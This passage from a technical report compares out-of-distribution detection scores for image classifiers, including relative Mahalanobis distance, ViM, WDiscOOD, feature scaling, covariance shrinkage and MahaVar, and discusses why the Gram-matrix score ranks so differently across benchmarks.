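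The relative distance can still detect an input between well-separated class means. An input at 0 in the class coordinate is four standard deviations from both means and has a relative distance of 16. The relative distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so 16 is more than 11 standard deviations above their average. The Mahalanobis distance rises by only about 15, a third of its standard deviation, which is too little to detect the input.

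Real out-of-distribution images often resemble this second case. In *MahaVar*, familiar images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lie close to one class mean and far from the rest, while OOD images are comparatively far from every mean, with no clear nearest class. *MahaVar* therefore adds the variance of an image's distances across classes to the usual minimum distance. For squared distances, the term |w|² is the same for every class, so this variance also depends only on the class-mean subspace. The score's information about the other directions comes from the minimum distance.

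### How many directions drop out

The number of directions without any effect on the score depends on the number of features and classes.

| Network and training set | Features | Largest possible class-mean subspace | Directions without effect, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 9 | 503 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 512 | 99 | 413 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 640 | 99 | 541 |
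| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 2,048 | 999 | 1,049 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | 768 | 768 | 0 |

This agrees well with Ren and colleagues' measurements on the Wide ResNet, where the contributions to the relative distance were close to zero beyond the first 120 directions.

The CIFAR-10 case is more worrying. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the signal for detecting house numbers lay mostly outside the nine directions that separate the classes, which is roughly the part the subtraction removes. Yet on the OpenOOD benchmark the relative distance beats the plain one on far-OOD images for both CIFAR sets, so many such images must also move within the class-mean subspace. The derivation shows that a new kind of input need not do so.

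With more classes than features, as for the vision transformer in the table, the class means generally differ at least slightly in every direction. The relative distance then gives direction j a weight of bⱼ/(1 + bⱼ) rather than zero. Suppose the variance of the class means in some direction is 1% of the variance within classes. An input 20 within-class standard deviations out in that direction adds about 4 to the relative distance on average, compared with 400 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The term −2 w·mₖ shifts the 4 up or down by about another 4, depending on the class. A direction in which the class means vary as much as the members of a class keeps half its weight.

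Adding the same small constant to the diagonals of both covariance matrices leaves their difference unchanged, so the relative distance still misses outliers in the shared directions. Some software instead uses unbiased covariance estimates, which divide by N − K for the classes and by N − 1 for the background. The shared directions then no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder makes an outlier look slightly more normal. For CIFAR-100, an extra distance of 400 in a shared direction would lower the relative distance by about 0.8.

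### The residual score and ViM

Several detectors use the directions that the relative distance discards. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from a similar gap in the logits. Any component of the feature vector perpendicular to the weights of every class has no effect on the logits. *ViM* cites earlier work in which researchers drastically altered images while changing only this component of their features. The altered images no longer resembled any training image, but the network remained confident, so such inputs exist as actual images and not only as points in feature space.

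Their residual score assumes that familiar feature vectors lie close to a flat subspace, and it measures how far an input lies from it:

1. Shift the feature vectors so that the classification layer needs no constant term.
2. Find the directions in which the training vectors are largest on average, using the eigenvectors of their matrix of products.
3. Keep the leading directions as the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues keep 1,000 if the network has more than 1,500 features, and 512 otherwise.
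4. Remove the part of a new vector that lies in this subspace. The length of the remainder r is the score.

The residual score has the opposite weakness to the relative distance. It uses no class information, so an unfamiliar object gets a normal score if its features stay within the principal subspace, even if they are far from every class mean.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the logits. It treats "out-of-distribution" as an additional class with the logit α|r|. The constant α is the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the new logit on the same scale as the others. The softmax probability of the additional class is the score. An equivalent form, which ranks inputs identically, is

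α|r| − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The second term is the energy score, so ViM adds a scaled residual to the energy. If the average largest logit is 10 and the average residual length is 5, then α = 2. An image with logits of 10, 2 and 1 and a residual length of 5 then gets a virtual logit of 10 and a probability of about 50% for the additional class. With the same logits and a residual length of 8, the virtual logit is 16 and the probability is 99.8%.

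Wang and colleagues tested the scores on a BiT network trained on ImageNet-1K. The OOD sets included ImageNet-O, 2,000 images selected because detectors misclassify them as in-distribution. The table gives the average residual length and the AUROC (in percent) for each OOD set.

| OOD set | Residual length | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 84.5 | 76.8 | 85.7 | 89.3 |
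| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 83.1 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 83.9 |
| Textures | 8.16 | 81.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 98.9 |

The residual score is excellent on Textures, where residuals are longest, and weakest on iNaturalist, where they are shortest. Telling unfamiliar species from familiar ones requires class information, which the residual lacks. ViM does better than either of its components on all four sets, although another score based on softmax probabilities beat it on iNaturalist, with 93.0%. Wang and colleagues also warn that a specialised score can more easily do well on a collection with a single theme, such as Textures, than on a varied one.

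ViM gives the residual only limited influence. Because of how α is defined, a residual 18% longer than average raises the virtual logit by 18% of the average largest logit, which may be less than the normal variation between images. Wang and colleagues tried larger and smaller values of α, but the original value worked best overall. Other values could help on one OOD set but rarely on all of them.

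The length of the residual also weights all directions equally, although the residuals of familiar inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. *MaRS* replaces the length with a Mahalanobis distance computed within the residual space, which worked better on medical images.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that OOD inputs have larger residuals. For each test input, it subtracts f fᵀ from the within-class covariance, where f is the input's residual part. This is meant to make the distance more sensitive in that direction, but when the residual is large, its size hardly matters, much as in the relative distance. In an example with two features, each has a within-class variance of 1, and the class mean has no residual part. An input that differs from this mean by 11 in the principal direction and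 by 3 in the residual direction has a Mahalanobis distance of 121 + 9 = 130. The adjusted variance in the residual direction is 1 − 9 = −8, so the adjusted distance is 121 − 9/8 ≈ 119.9. With a residual of 30 instead of 3, the adjusted distance is 120.0. This insensitivity to large residuals would also explain why the adjusted scores vary less among familiar images in Guo and colleagues' tests.

### WDiscOOD: one distance for each subspace

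WDiscOOD, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *WDiscOOD*, base on whitened linear discriminant analysis, measures distances in both parts of feature space and adds them up. Its first step, whitening, is the same rescaling by the within-class covariance as in the derivation above. Discriminant analysis then finds the directions with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. The leading ones form the discriminative subspace, and everything perpendicular to them forms the residual subspace. Writing w_D and w_R for the input's two parts, and mₖ,D and m_R for the class means and the overall mean in the respective subspaces, the score is

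minₖ |w_D − mₖ,D| + α |w_R − m_R|

Chen and colleagues assume that familiar inputs cluster around their class means in the first subspace and around one common centre in the second. The residual score relies instead on familiar inputs having only a small component outside the principal subspace. For ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues use 1,000 discriminative directions, enough to contain the entire class-mean subspace of ImageNet-1K, so the residual subspace contains only directions that don't affect the relative distance.

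Without the weight α, squaring the two lengths before adding them would give the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in this case. Leaving them unsquared considerably reduces the spread. In the simulation, the 1,023 shared coordinates give familiar inputs a residual length of about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Squaring that length brings the standard deviation back to about 45.

The next table compares four scores on three inputs in the simulation. Each entry is the number of standard deviations the input's expected score lies above the average for familiar inputs. The residual score keeps one principal direction, and WDiscOOD uses one discriminative direction and α = 1.

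| Input | Mahalanobis | Relative | Residual | WDiscOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 3 in the class coordinate | 1.4 | 39 | 0 | 7.8 |
| At 0, between the class means | 0.3 | 11 | 0 | 3.4 |
| At +1, but 20 deviations out in a shared coordinate | 8.8 | −0.7 | 8.1 | 5.3 |

Only WDiscOOD gives all three inputs clearly higher scores than the familiar ones, though the best specialised score in each row raises them more. Setting the weight α to 5, the value Chen and colleagues use for ResNet-50, would make the noise in the residual length count five times as much and lower the AUROC for the simulation's original OOD groups from almost 100% to about 92%.

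On real images, the discarded directions contain a lot of information about whether an input is OOD. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the residual part of WDiscOOD alone had an average AUROC of 86.6% over six OOD sets, the same as the full Mahalanobis distance and higher than the 84.0% of Wang and colleagues' residual. Combining it with the discriminative part gave 87.2%. The discriminative part had a lower FPR95 on iNaturalist and two sets of scene photographs, while the residual part was better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O.

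Without whitening, this network's average FPR95 rose from 49.9% to 74.6%. The combined score beat both of its parts over a wide range of α, but Chen and colleagues measured this on the OOD test sets, and they used a different α for the vision transformer. A new user has to choose α without such guidance. However, unlike ViM, WDiscOOD needs no classification layer, so it also works with networks that produce only feature vectors.

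### When these scores should beat the relative distance

The derivation suggests that the additional directions should help when a network has many more features than classes and the unfamiliar inputs differ in ways that do not distinguish the known classes, such as texture, lighting or the recording device. The network's features must also respond to these differences, and not every network's do. The relative distance should do better when new kinds of object appear in otherwise familiar photographs, because the shared directions then contribute mostly noise.

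Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared their scores with the relative distance. Janiak and colleagues compared ViM with it on 12 vision transformers, with ImageNet-1K as the training set. The average FPR95 was 38.2% for ViM and 37.2% for the relative distance. A small difference is expected for networks with about as many classes as features. ViM did better on five of the seven networks trained on a larger labelled version of ImageNet before ImageNet-1K, and on none of the other five. A plausible reason is that the larger collection left more usable information outside the class directions, but Janiak and colleagues did not test this.

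Detectors for near-OOD inputs can also have a blind spot by design. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) describes a score that uses only 16 directions per class, chosen to cover the features typical of that class, and discards the rest. Within those 16 directions, it computes a Mahalanobis distance using the predicted class's own covariance, which is feasible because a 16 × 16 matrix can be estimated from few images. The score is meant to accompany another detector.

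A system can supplement the relative distance in the same way, by checking the background distance against a second threshold. This takes almost no extra computation because the procedure already computes the background distance, which catches the outlier in the simulation. However, harmless covariate shift also affects the shared directions, so the second check may reject images that the relative distance alone would correctly accept.

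## Choosing and preparing the features

A score can only use what the feature vectors contain, and the same score can do well on one network and badly on another. Before computing any distance, an engineer has to decide which layers to read, whether to rescale the feature vectors and how to estimate the covariance matrix. Some can also choose between several trained networks. These decisions often matter more than the choice between the plain and the relative Mahalanobis distance.

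### Which layers to read

The penultimate layer is the usual starting point because using a single layer requires no layer weights. Earlier layers, which respond more to texture and colour, improved the Gram-matrix score mainly on far-OOD images.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) combines features from an early and a late layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A small trained layer merges 128 features from the second of the network's four stages with 512 from the last. Ray scales the merged vector to length one and computes its Mahalanobis distance. A separate small network then computes the final score from this distance, the similarity to the closest class mean and the spread of the softmax probabilities. Ray trained this network on in-distribution images, plus 5,000 SVHN images and 2,000 images of random noise, so the method needs OOD examples for training.

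| OOD set | Last stage only | Second and last stages |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Random noise | 98.6% | 99.8% |

The AUROC rises for the two far-OOD sets and stays the same for the near-OOD set, as with the Gram-matrix score. But each figure comes from a single training run. When Ray retrained the two-stage version five times, the AUROC on SVHN had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the gain there could be partly due to chance.

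Early-layer features also change with harmless differences in style. Including these layers makes sense if the detector should flag a change of texture or recording device, but less sense if the classifier is supposed to work despite that change.

### The length of the feature vector

The feature norm is the length of a feature vector, |z| = √(Σⱼ zⱼ²). Müller and Hein traced many failures of the Mahalanobis distance to variation in this norm.

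If the features of a class were Gaussian with mean μₖ and covariance C, the squared length would average

tr(C) + |μₖ|²

where tr(C) is the sum of the variances. With many features, the lengths of individual vectors would stay close to the square root of this value. In the simulation from the previous section, for example, the residual length was about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

Müller and Hein compared this prediction with the features of SwinV2, the accurate vision transformer on which the Mahalanobis distance did badly. They drew artificial vectors from the fitted Gaussians and found that their lengths hardly varied within a class. The lengths of real training vectors varied widely, both within classes and between them, and included many extreme values, so a single covariance matrix is too wide for some classes and too narrow for others.

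On this network, the Mahalanobis distance also rises with the length of the feature vector, whether or not the image is familiar. Müller and Hein scaled the feature vectors of OOD images and left the ID vectors unchanged. The detector flagged every OOD image when they doubled the vectors and none when they halved them, and it also classified a vector of zeros as ID.

A training image's Mahalanobis distance from its own class mean averages 1,024 here, the number of SwinV2's features. A vector of zeros has no random variation, so its distance from class k is μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ. If this is below 1,024 for any class, the vector of zeros looks more normal than the average training image.

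Black or single-coloured images activate few channels, so they tend to produce short feature vectors. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of simple artificial images and counted a method as failing on a set if its FPR95 was 10% or more. The Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 sets with SwinV2 and on 14 with a vision transformer pre-trained by CLIP's method. Photographs of unfamiliar objects often had longer vectors than familiar images. Flagging short vectors would therefore catch blank images but miss many unfamiliar objects.

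Müller and Hein's correction, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length:

ẑ = z/|z|

Scaling each feature vector to length 1 keeps only its direction, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). The class means and the covariance matrix must come from the scaled training vectors, and every new vector needs the same scaling. For SwinV2, scaling lowers the mismatch between the class variances and the shared ones from 0.26 to 0.12. With scaling, none of the 17 artificial sets failed on either network.

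Müller and Hein tested the correction on 44 ImageNet-1K classifiers. The table shows the FPR95 in percent, averaged over five OOD sets. "Pre-trained" means the network first learned from a larger dataset, and "augreg" is a training recipe that combines augmentation and regularisation.

| Network | MD | MD, scaled | RMD | RMD, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pre-trained | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 |
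| DeiT3-B, pre-trained | 39.8 | 32.5 | 37.9 | 32.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pre-trained | 25.0 | 21.0 | 25.9 | 24.4 |
| ViT-B, pre-trained, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, pre-trained, augreg2 | 54.2 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 44.4 | 38.3 | 51.8 | 64.7 |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |

Scaling improved the plain distance on 41 networks and the relative distance on 39, but the average gain was smaller for the relative distance (2.9 points, compared with 7.6). On the two near-OOD sets, the relative distance has a lower FPR95 than the plain distance when neither is scaled (58.8% against 62.5%), but the two are almost equal with scaling (53.3% and 52.9%). Much of the relative distance's advantage on near-OOD images therefore seems to come from correcting a problem that scaling also corrects.

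Scaling made the relative distance clearly worse on three ordinary ResNets, and only for far-OOD images. For ResNet-50, it lowered the near-OOD FPR95 from 64.6% to 62.4% but raised the far-OOD FPR95 from 61.2% to 75.7%. Feature length may help to reveal far-OOD images in these networks. Even without scaling, the relative distance was much worse at detecting far-OOD images with ResNet-50 than the plain distance, which had an FPR95 of 32.2%. This fits the derivation in the previous section, because the relative distance ignores more than half of ResNet-50's directions.

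The base and large pre-trained augreg transformers also got worse with scaling. Their feature lengths already vary about as little as the Gaussian model predicts, so there is nothing to correct. The augreg2 network started from the same pre-trained weights as the base-size one but was fine-tuned differently. It is slightly more accurate, but its unscaled FPR95 is 54.2%, compared with 25.7% for the base-size augreg network. An engineer therefore can't tell from a network's design whether it needs scaling.

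Other studies confirm the benefit, but its size varies. In *MahaVar*, scaling raised the AUROC of a ResNet-18 from 66.9% to 82.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.1% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10. Janiak and colleagues found much smaller gains on 12 vision transformers, where the average FPR95 started at 37.2% for both distances and fell to 36.0% for the plain distance and 36.1% for the relative one.

Janiak and colleagues also tried scaling by different amounts:

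ẑ = z/|z|^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 1 scales it to length one. With β = 0.5, lengths of 4 and 16 become 2 and 4, so differences in length shrink without disappearing. Negative values enlarge them. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD sets. Choosing it for each network from ID images alone gave an average FPR95 of 35.3% for the plain distance and 35.8% for the relative one. Both are less than one percentage point better than with β = 1, which remains a sensible default.

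### Estimating the covariance

The covariance matrix has an inverse only if there are enough training images. With N images in K classes, the differences from the class means span at most N − K directions, so N − K must be at least D, the number of features. Ten classes with 100 images each give at most 990 directions, too few for the 2,048 features of ResNet-50.

Barely enough images is still too few. Some directions get too small a variance by chance, and inverting the matrix then gives them too much weight. For Gaussian features, the distance of a new image from its own class mean averages about

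D × N/(N − K − D − 1)

if one ignores the small errors in the class means. With 512 features and ten classes, this is 517 for 50,000 training images but 1,073 for 1,000. The training images themselves average 512 in both cases. With little data, familiar new images therefore look far more unusual than the training images, and much of the difference is estimation error.

Shrinkage reduces this error by pulling the matrix towards one with equal variances:

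C′ = (1 − a)C + a t I

Here t is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and a is a number between 0 and 1. If t = 0.1 and a = 0.01, a variance of 0.0001 rises to about 0.0011, which cuts that direction's weight by a factor of 11, while a variance of 5 changes by only 1%. The directions that lose weight are the hardest to estimate, but they can also hold the signal for far-OOD inputs, so a should be no larger than necessary.

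Many programs add a fixed constant to the diagonal instead, and the right constant depends on the scale of the features. Once all vectors are scaled to length 1, the feature variances add up to at most 1, so with 512 features they average at most 0.002. A constant of 0.01 is negligible when variances are near 1, but after scaling it would exceed the variance in most directions. Ray uses 0.00001 on scaled features.

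The relative distance requires adding the same constant to both covariance matrices, but applying the same shrinkage formula to both does not guarantee this. The background covariance includes the spread of the class means, so its average variance is larger and the formula adds more to it.

Guo and colleagues go further and adjust the covariance matrix for every test image, as described in the previous section. They also scale all vectors to length one. Compared with the plain Mahalanobis distance, their method raised the AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 68.4% to 87.4% for ResNet-50, but only from 87.9% to 88.1% for SwinV2-B, and the AUROC for a ViT stayed at 94.3%.

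Scaling probably accounts for a large part of the ResNet-50 gain. When Guo and colleagues tested the method's components, a Mahalanobis distance on scaled features already reached 82.5% without the adjustment. That version used a covariance matrix that includes the spread between classes. The test did not include scaled features with the usual within-class matrix (Mahalanobis++), so the benefit of the adjustment remains unclear.

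Guo and colleagues' main comparisons also leave out the relative distance, but the formula shows how the adjustment would affect it. If an image's residual part adds p to the ordinary distance before the adjustment, it adds p/(1 − p) afterward, which is close to −1 when p is large. Suppose the classes and the background have the same mean and covariance in the residual directions. Adjusting both matrices then changes both distances equally, so the relative distance stays the same. Adjusting only the class matrix lowers the relative distance by about 101 when p = 100, which makes an obvious outlier look extremely normal.

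### Choosing between networks

Janiak and colleagues found that even accuracy gains of more than ten points often did not improve detection. The training data seem to matter more. The table shows the average FPR95 of the scaled Mahalanobis distance for pairs of networks from Müller and Hein's tests.

| Network | ImageNet-1K only | Pre-trained on a larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 44.6% | 24.3% |
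| ConvNeXtV2-B | 37.5% | 21.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 46.7% | 32.5% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 48.0% | 28.3% |

Pre-training lowers the FPR95 by 13 to 20 points in every pair. An older pre-trained ViT-B also had a lower FPR95 than a large ConvNeXtV2 trained only on ImageNet-1K (27.5% against 36.2%), although the ViT-B was less accurate (81.8% against 86.1%). Some of this advantage may not carry over to other OOD inputs, because the larger collection used for pre-training is an extended version of ImageNet that probably includes many of the categories in SSB-hard, one of the five OOD sets.

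Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID features that predict how well Mahalanobis scores work. Two were informative in combination.

The first is the local intrinsic dimension m, roughly the number of directions in which neighbouring feature vectors spread out. In a region with m dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵐ. Janiak and colleagues estimate m from the distances r₁ to r₅₀ between a vector and its 50 nearest neighbours, and average the result over the dataset:

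m = −1 / [(1/50) Σⱼ log(rⱼ/r₅₀)]

The second is the spectral slope s. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class covariance matrix's eigenvalues, plotted against their rank from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that a few directions account for most of the variation within classes.

Across networks, a smaller product m|s| was associated with a lower FPR95 for the plain, relative and marginal distances. Computing the product requires only ID images, but it can't replace a test with OOD images because it describes the ID features and not where the features of OOD images will lie.

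Janiak and colleagues also use the product to choose β within a single network, computing it for values of β from −2 to 2. The product usually rises and then falls, and they pick the β at the peak, even though a small product was the good sign when comparing networks. For networks where the curve dips instead, they pick the lowest point. They explain the two patterns by how much the scores of familiar images vary as β changes. A formula based on m, s and the curvature of the spectrum correlated only moderately with this variation (median rank correlation 0.54).

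The choice of features also depends on the type of score. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative Mahalanobis distance improved most on the plain distance for networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which agrees with Ren and colleagues' 2021 results. With the relative distance, a network without fine-tuning sometimes matched its fine-tuned version. Janiak and colleagues recommend choosing the scaling from in-distribution data and using the score alongside other safeguards, such as monitoring and audits.

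### Neural collapse and the spread of distances

Neural collapse is a pattern that emerges when training continues long after a network classifies its training images correctly. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the class means become equally far from the overall mean and equally far from one another. Three class means, for example, form an equilateral triangle. This arrangement needs K − 1 dimensions for K classes, so a ViT-B with 768 features cannot achieve it for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Most networks show the pattern only partly.

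*MahaVar* uses this geometry to improve on Mahalanobis++. Under complete collapse, a familiar image has a distance of zero from its own class mean and the same squared distance d² from all the others. The variance of the squared distances across classes is then

d⁴(K − 1)/K²

The variance is smaller for OOD images, whose distances are more alike. *MahaVar* subtracts it from the smallest distance, with all distances computed from scaled vectors:

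S(z) = minₖ MDₖ(z) − α Varₖ[MDₖ(z)]

As before, a large value marks the image as unusual. Suppose there are four classes and two images have the following distances:

| Image | Distances from the class means | Minimum | Variance | Score with α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8, 26, 26, 26 | 8 | 60.75 | 4.96 |
| Unfamiliar | 8, 14, 14, 16 | 8 | 9 | 7.55 |

The variance can distinguish images that the minimum distance cannot tell apart. On its own, it is a weak score, with an average AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet-1K across a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B. Adding it to Mahalanobis++ raised the average AUROC from 87.7% to 88.6% and lowered the FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. Results improved on both near-OOD sets and stayed the same on Textures.

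The number of features affects the gain. It was 1.2 points of AUROC for ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have at least as many features as classes, but 0.3 points for ViT-B, which has fewer features than classes.

The weight α is a practical obstacle, because *MahaVar* tunes it on OOD images. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.1. For ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%, a bigger loss than the variance term's usual gain. A ratio version that needs no α did about as well on ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 88.4% compared with 88.2% for the weighted version.

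*MahaVar* also proves that familiar images have larger variance than OOD images, but only under strict conditions. One version of the proof requires the OOD image's feature vector to be nearly perpendicular to every class mean. If the class means have length close to 1 and familiar vectors lie within 0.2 of them, the dot product with each mean must stay below about 0.27 for ten classes and 0.025 for a thousand. A near-OOD image that resembles one of the classes would often exceed these limits, so the main evidence for the variance term is the measured gains.

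Ray encouraged collapse during training by adding centre loss, a penalty on the squared distance between each feature vector and its class mean. The average AUROC over the three OOD sets was 93.7% with centre loss and 94.8% without it, even though the penalty tripled Ray's measure of how compact the classes are and slightly raised the accuracy, from 93.1% to 93.4%. Ray suggests that very tight classes make the covariance matrix hard to invert reliably and leave less room to separate unfamiliar inputs from the classes.

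The evidence for this effect is weak. Ray trained the version without centre loss only once, and that run only narrowly beat the best of five runs with centre loss, whose averages ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%. The final score also depends on the second network and its OOD training images, so the result may not hold for the Mahalanobis distance alone. The result is enough to justify testing centre loss before using it with a detector, but it doesn't prove that compact classes are harmful.

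### A checklist

1. If several networks are available, prefer one pre-trained on a large, varied collection, and compare the candidates on OOD images instead of by accuracy.
2. Start with the penultimate layer. Add earlier layers only if changes in texture, style or device should count as unusual.
3. Compare the lengths of the training vectors with those of vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussians. If the real lengths vary much more, scale all vectors to length one and recompute the means and covariances.
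4. Check that N − K is many times larger than D. If it is not, use shrinkage or a network with fewer features.
5. Set any constant on the diagonal after scaling, and use the same one in both matrices of the relative distance.
6. Compute the plain and the relative distance with and without scaling, and look at near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, especially for ResNets.
7. Consider the variance term only if there are at least as many features as classes and OOD images are available for choosing α.

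## How the scores compare on shared benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose a score and also choose the networks and test images. A shared benchmark tests every score on the same networks and images. Three benchmarks cover most of the scores in this report, and the ranking of the scores differs greatly between them.

### Three benchmarks side by side

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and used a publicly available ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. They averaged the AUROC separately over the near-OOD sets and the far-OOD sets. They tuned any settings a score had on separate OOD images from classes that do not occur in the test sets.

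*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) introduces three benchmarks built from medical images and tests 24 post-hoc scores on them, but not the Gram-matrix score. In its histology task, the network sorts small patches of stained tumour tissue into those with dividing cells, those with cells that only look like they are dividing, and those with neither. Near-OOD patches show other types of tumour, from humans and dogs, and most also come from a different scanner. Far-OOD patches show cells from cervical and breast samples.

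ICONIC-444, the collection that Krumpl and colleagues photographed in a sorting machine, has four classification tasks: 7 kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 foods. Krumpl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a small transformer called CCT three times each on every task, and they report averages over all 24 networks.

The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent. The multi-layer distance is the version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers.

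| Score | CIFAR-10 (OpenOOD) | ImageNet-1K (OpenOOD) | Histology (OpenMIBOOD) | Industrial (ICONIC-444) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 | 55.9 / 80.9 | 79.9 / 85.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 | 61.6 / 90.2 | 84.3 / 92.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 | 63.2 / 90.9 | 82.3 / 87.8 |
| Multi-layer distance | 60.4 / 73.9 | 49.7 / 67.5 | 91.8 / 100 | – |
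| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 / 92.2 | 77.0 / 86.4 | 52.2 / 60.7 | 83.0 / 84.6 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 72.1 / 92.7 | 62.7 / 84.8 | 85.5 / 93.6 |
| Gram-matrix score | 58.7 / 71.7 | 61.7 / 79.7 | – | 88.1 / 94.0 |

The columns differ in difficulty, so only the order within a column is informative. The nearest-neighbour score is the most consistent on far-OOD images, with at least 90% in all four columns, but it falls below the softmax baseline on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K.

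Scores outside this table are similarly inconsistent. ASH, which removes small activations before computing the logits, is the best post-hoc score in both groups on ImageNet-1K, with 78.2% and 95.7%. On ICONIC-444, its two versions reach only 85.7% and 66.3% on far-OOD images.

Two reversals in the table need an explanation. The Gram-matrix score ranks 18th of 20 post-hoc scores in both groups on CIFAR-10 but first of 22 on ICONIC-444. The relative Mahalanobis distance does better than the plain Mahalanobis distance on far-OOD images in OpenOOD but worse in the other two benchmarks.

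### Why the Gram-matrix score does badly on one benchmark and best on another

Part of the drop since the original tests comes from the choice of test images. Zhang and colleagues leave out the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect. Sastry and Oore's results already showed that the Gram matrix score does much better on resized photographs than on crops of the same photographs.

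But OpenOOD still includes SVHN, where the original AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network was 99.5%. SVHN is one of four sets in the far-OOD average of 71.7%, so even if the score still reached 99.5% there, it would average only about 62% on MNIST, Textures and Places365. That is surprisingly low for handwritten digits and surface textures, which differ from CIFAR-10 in the small-scale patterns that the score usually detects well. Artefacts of this kind also can't explain the score's success on ICONIC-444, where the same machine photographed the familiar foods and the far-OOD objects.

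Differences in the code are a more likely cause. The related code in PyTorch-OOD compares a sum over channels with one pooled range. Suppose a layer has 512 channels and each row sum lies between 1 and 10. The pooled range is then 1 to 10, but the sum over channels is between 512 and 5,120. Every image's sum is far above the range, so the deviation mostly measures how strongly the layer responds overall. It loses most of the information about which channels respond together, which is the reason for computing a Gram matrix.

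Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) had modified to test 20 scores in *A noisy elephant in the room*. The next table compares the results of those tests for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the far-OOD results from OpenOOD. The tests used seven OOD sets, including MNIST, SVHN, Textures, satellite images and photographs of food.

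| Score | OpenOOD, mean of 4 sets | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, median of 7 sets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 90.7 | 91.3 | +0.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.0 | 93.6 | +0.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 92.2 | 92.9 | +0.7 |
| ViM | 93.5 | 95.7 | +2.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.7 | 96.1 | +6.4 |
| Multi-layer distance | 73.9 | 92.6 | +18.7 |
| Gram-matrix score | 71.7 | 94.5 | +22.7 |

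The second column of results is favorable to every score because it shows each one on the network where it performed best. This selection and the use of a median add less than one point for three of the scores, while the Gram-matrix score gains almost 23 points. The multi-layer distance also gains 18.7 points, so the difference in code can't be the whole explanation, and some of the increase must come from something that helps multi-layer scores in general, such as the choice of network or OOD sets. Separating these causes would require running both implementations on the same networks and images.

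Another library, scio, has a *Gram* score that uses orders up to 8 by default and replaces the minimum and maximum with the 10% and 90% quantiles. A published result for "Gram" can therefore refer to any of several scores, so anyone reproducing the original should first check the ranges and the layer normalisation in the code.

The images must affect the results as well as the code. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' tests, the Gram-matrix score worked best on ResNet-18 and was often worse than chance on CCT. Krumpl and colleagues used the same modified code and also tested a CCT, but the score was among the best there.

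One obvious difference is the background. Every photograph in ICONIC-444 has the same plain blue background, whereas a dog in CIFAR-10 may stand on grass, snow or a carpet. Each Gram-matrix entry sums products over all positions, including the background. Suppose the objects of a class contribute 10 to 12 to an entry, and a constant background always adds 5. The range is then 15 to 17, and an unfamiliar object that contributes 14 gives 19, which is outside it. If backgrounds instead add anything from 0 to 10, the range widens to 10 to 22, and 19 falls inside it.

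Krumpl and colleagues measured several signs of this uniformity. Pixel values vary less in ICONIC-444 than in ImageNet (0.154 against 0.226), and the classes are farther apart relative to their own spread (a ratio of 3.67 against 1.31), though the two ratios come from different networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues did not test the score on the same objects with varied backgrounds, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The score also reaches 94.5% on CIFAR-10, so it does not require a uniform background.

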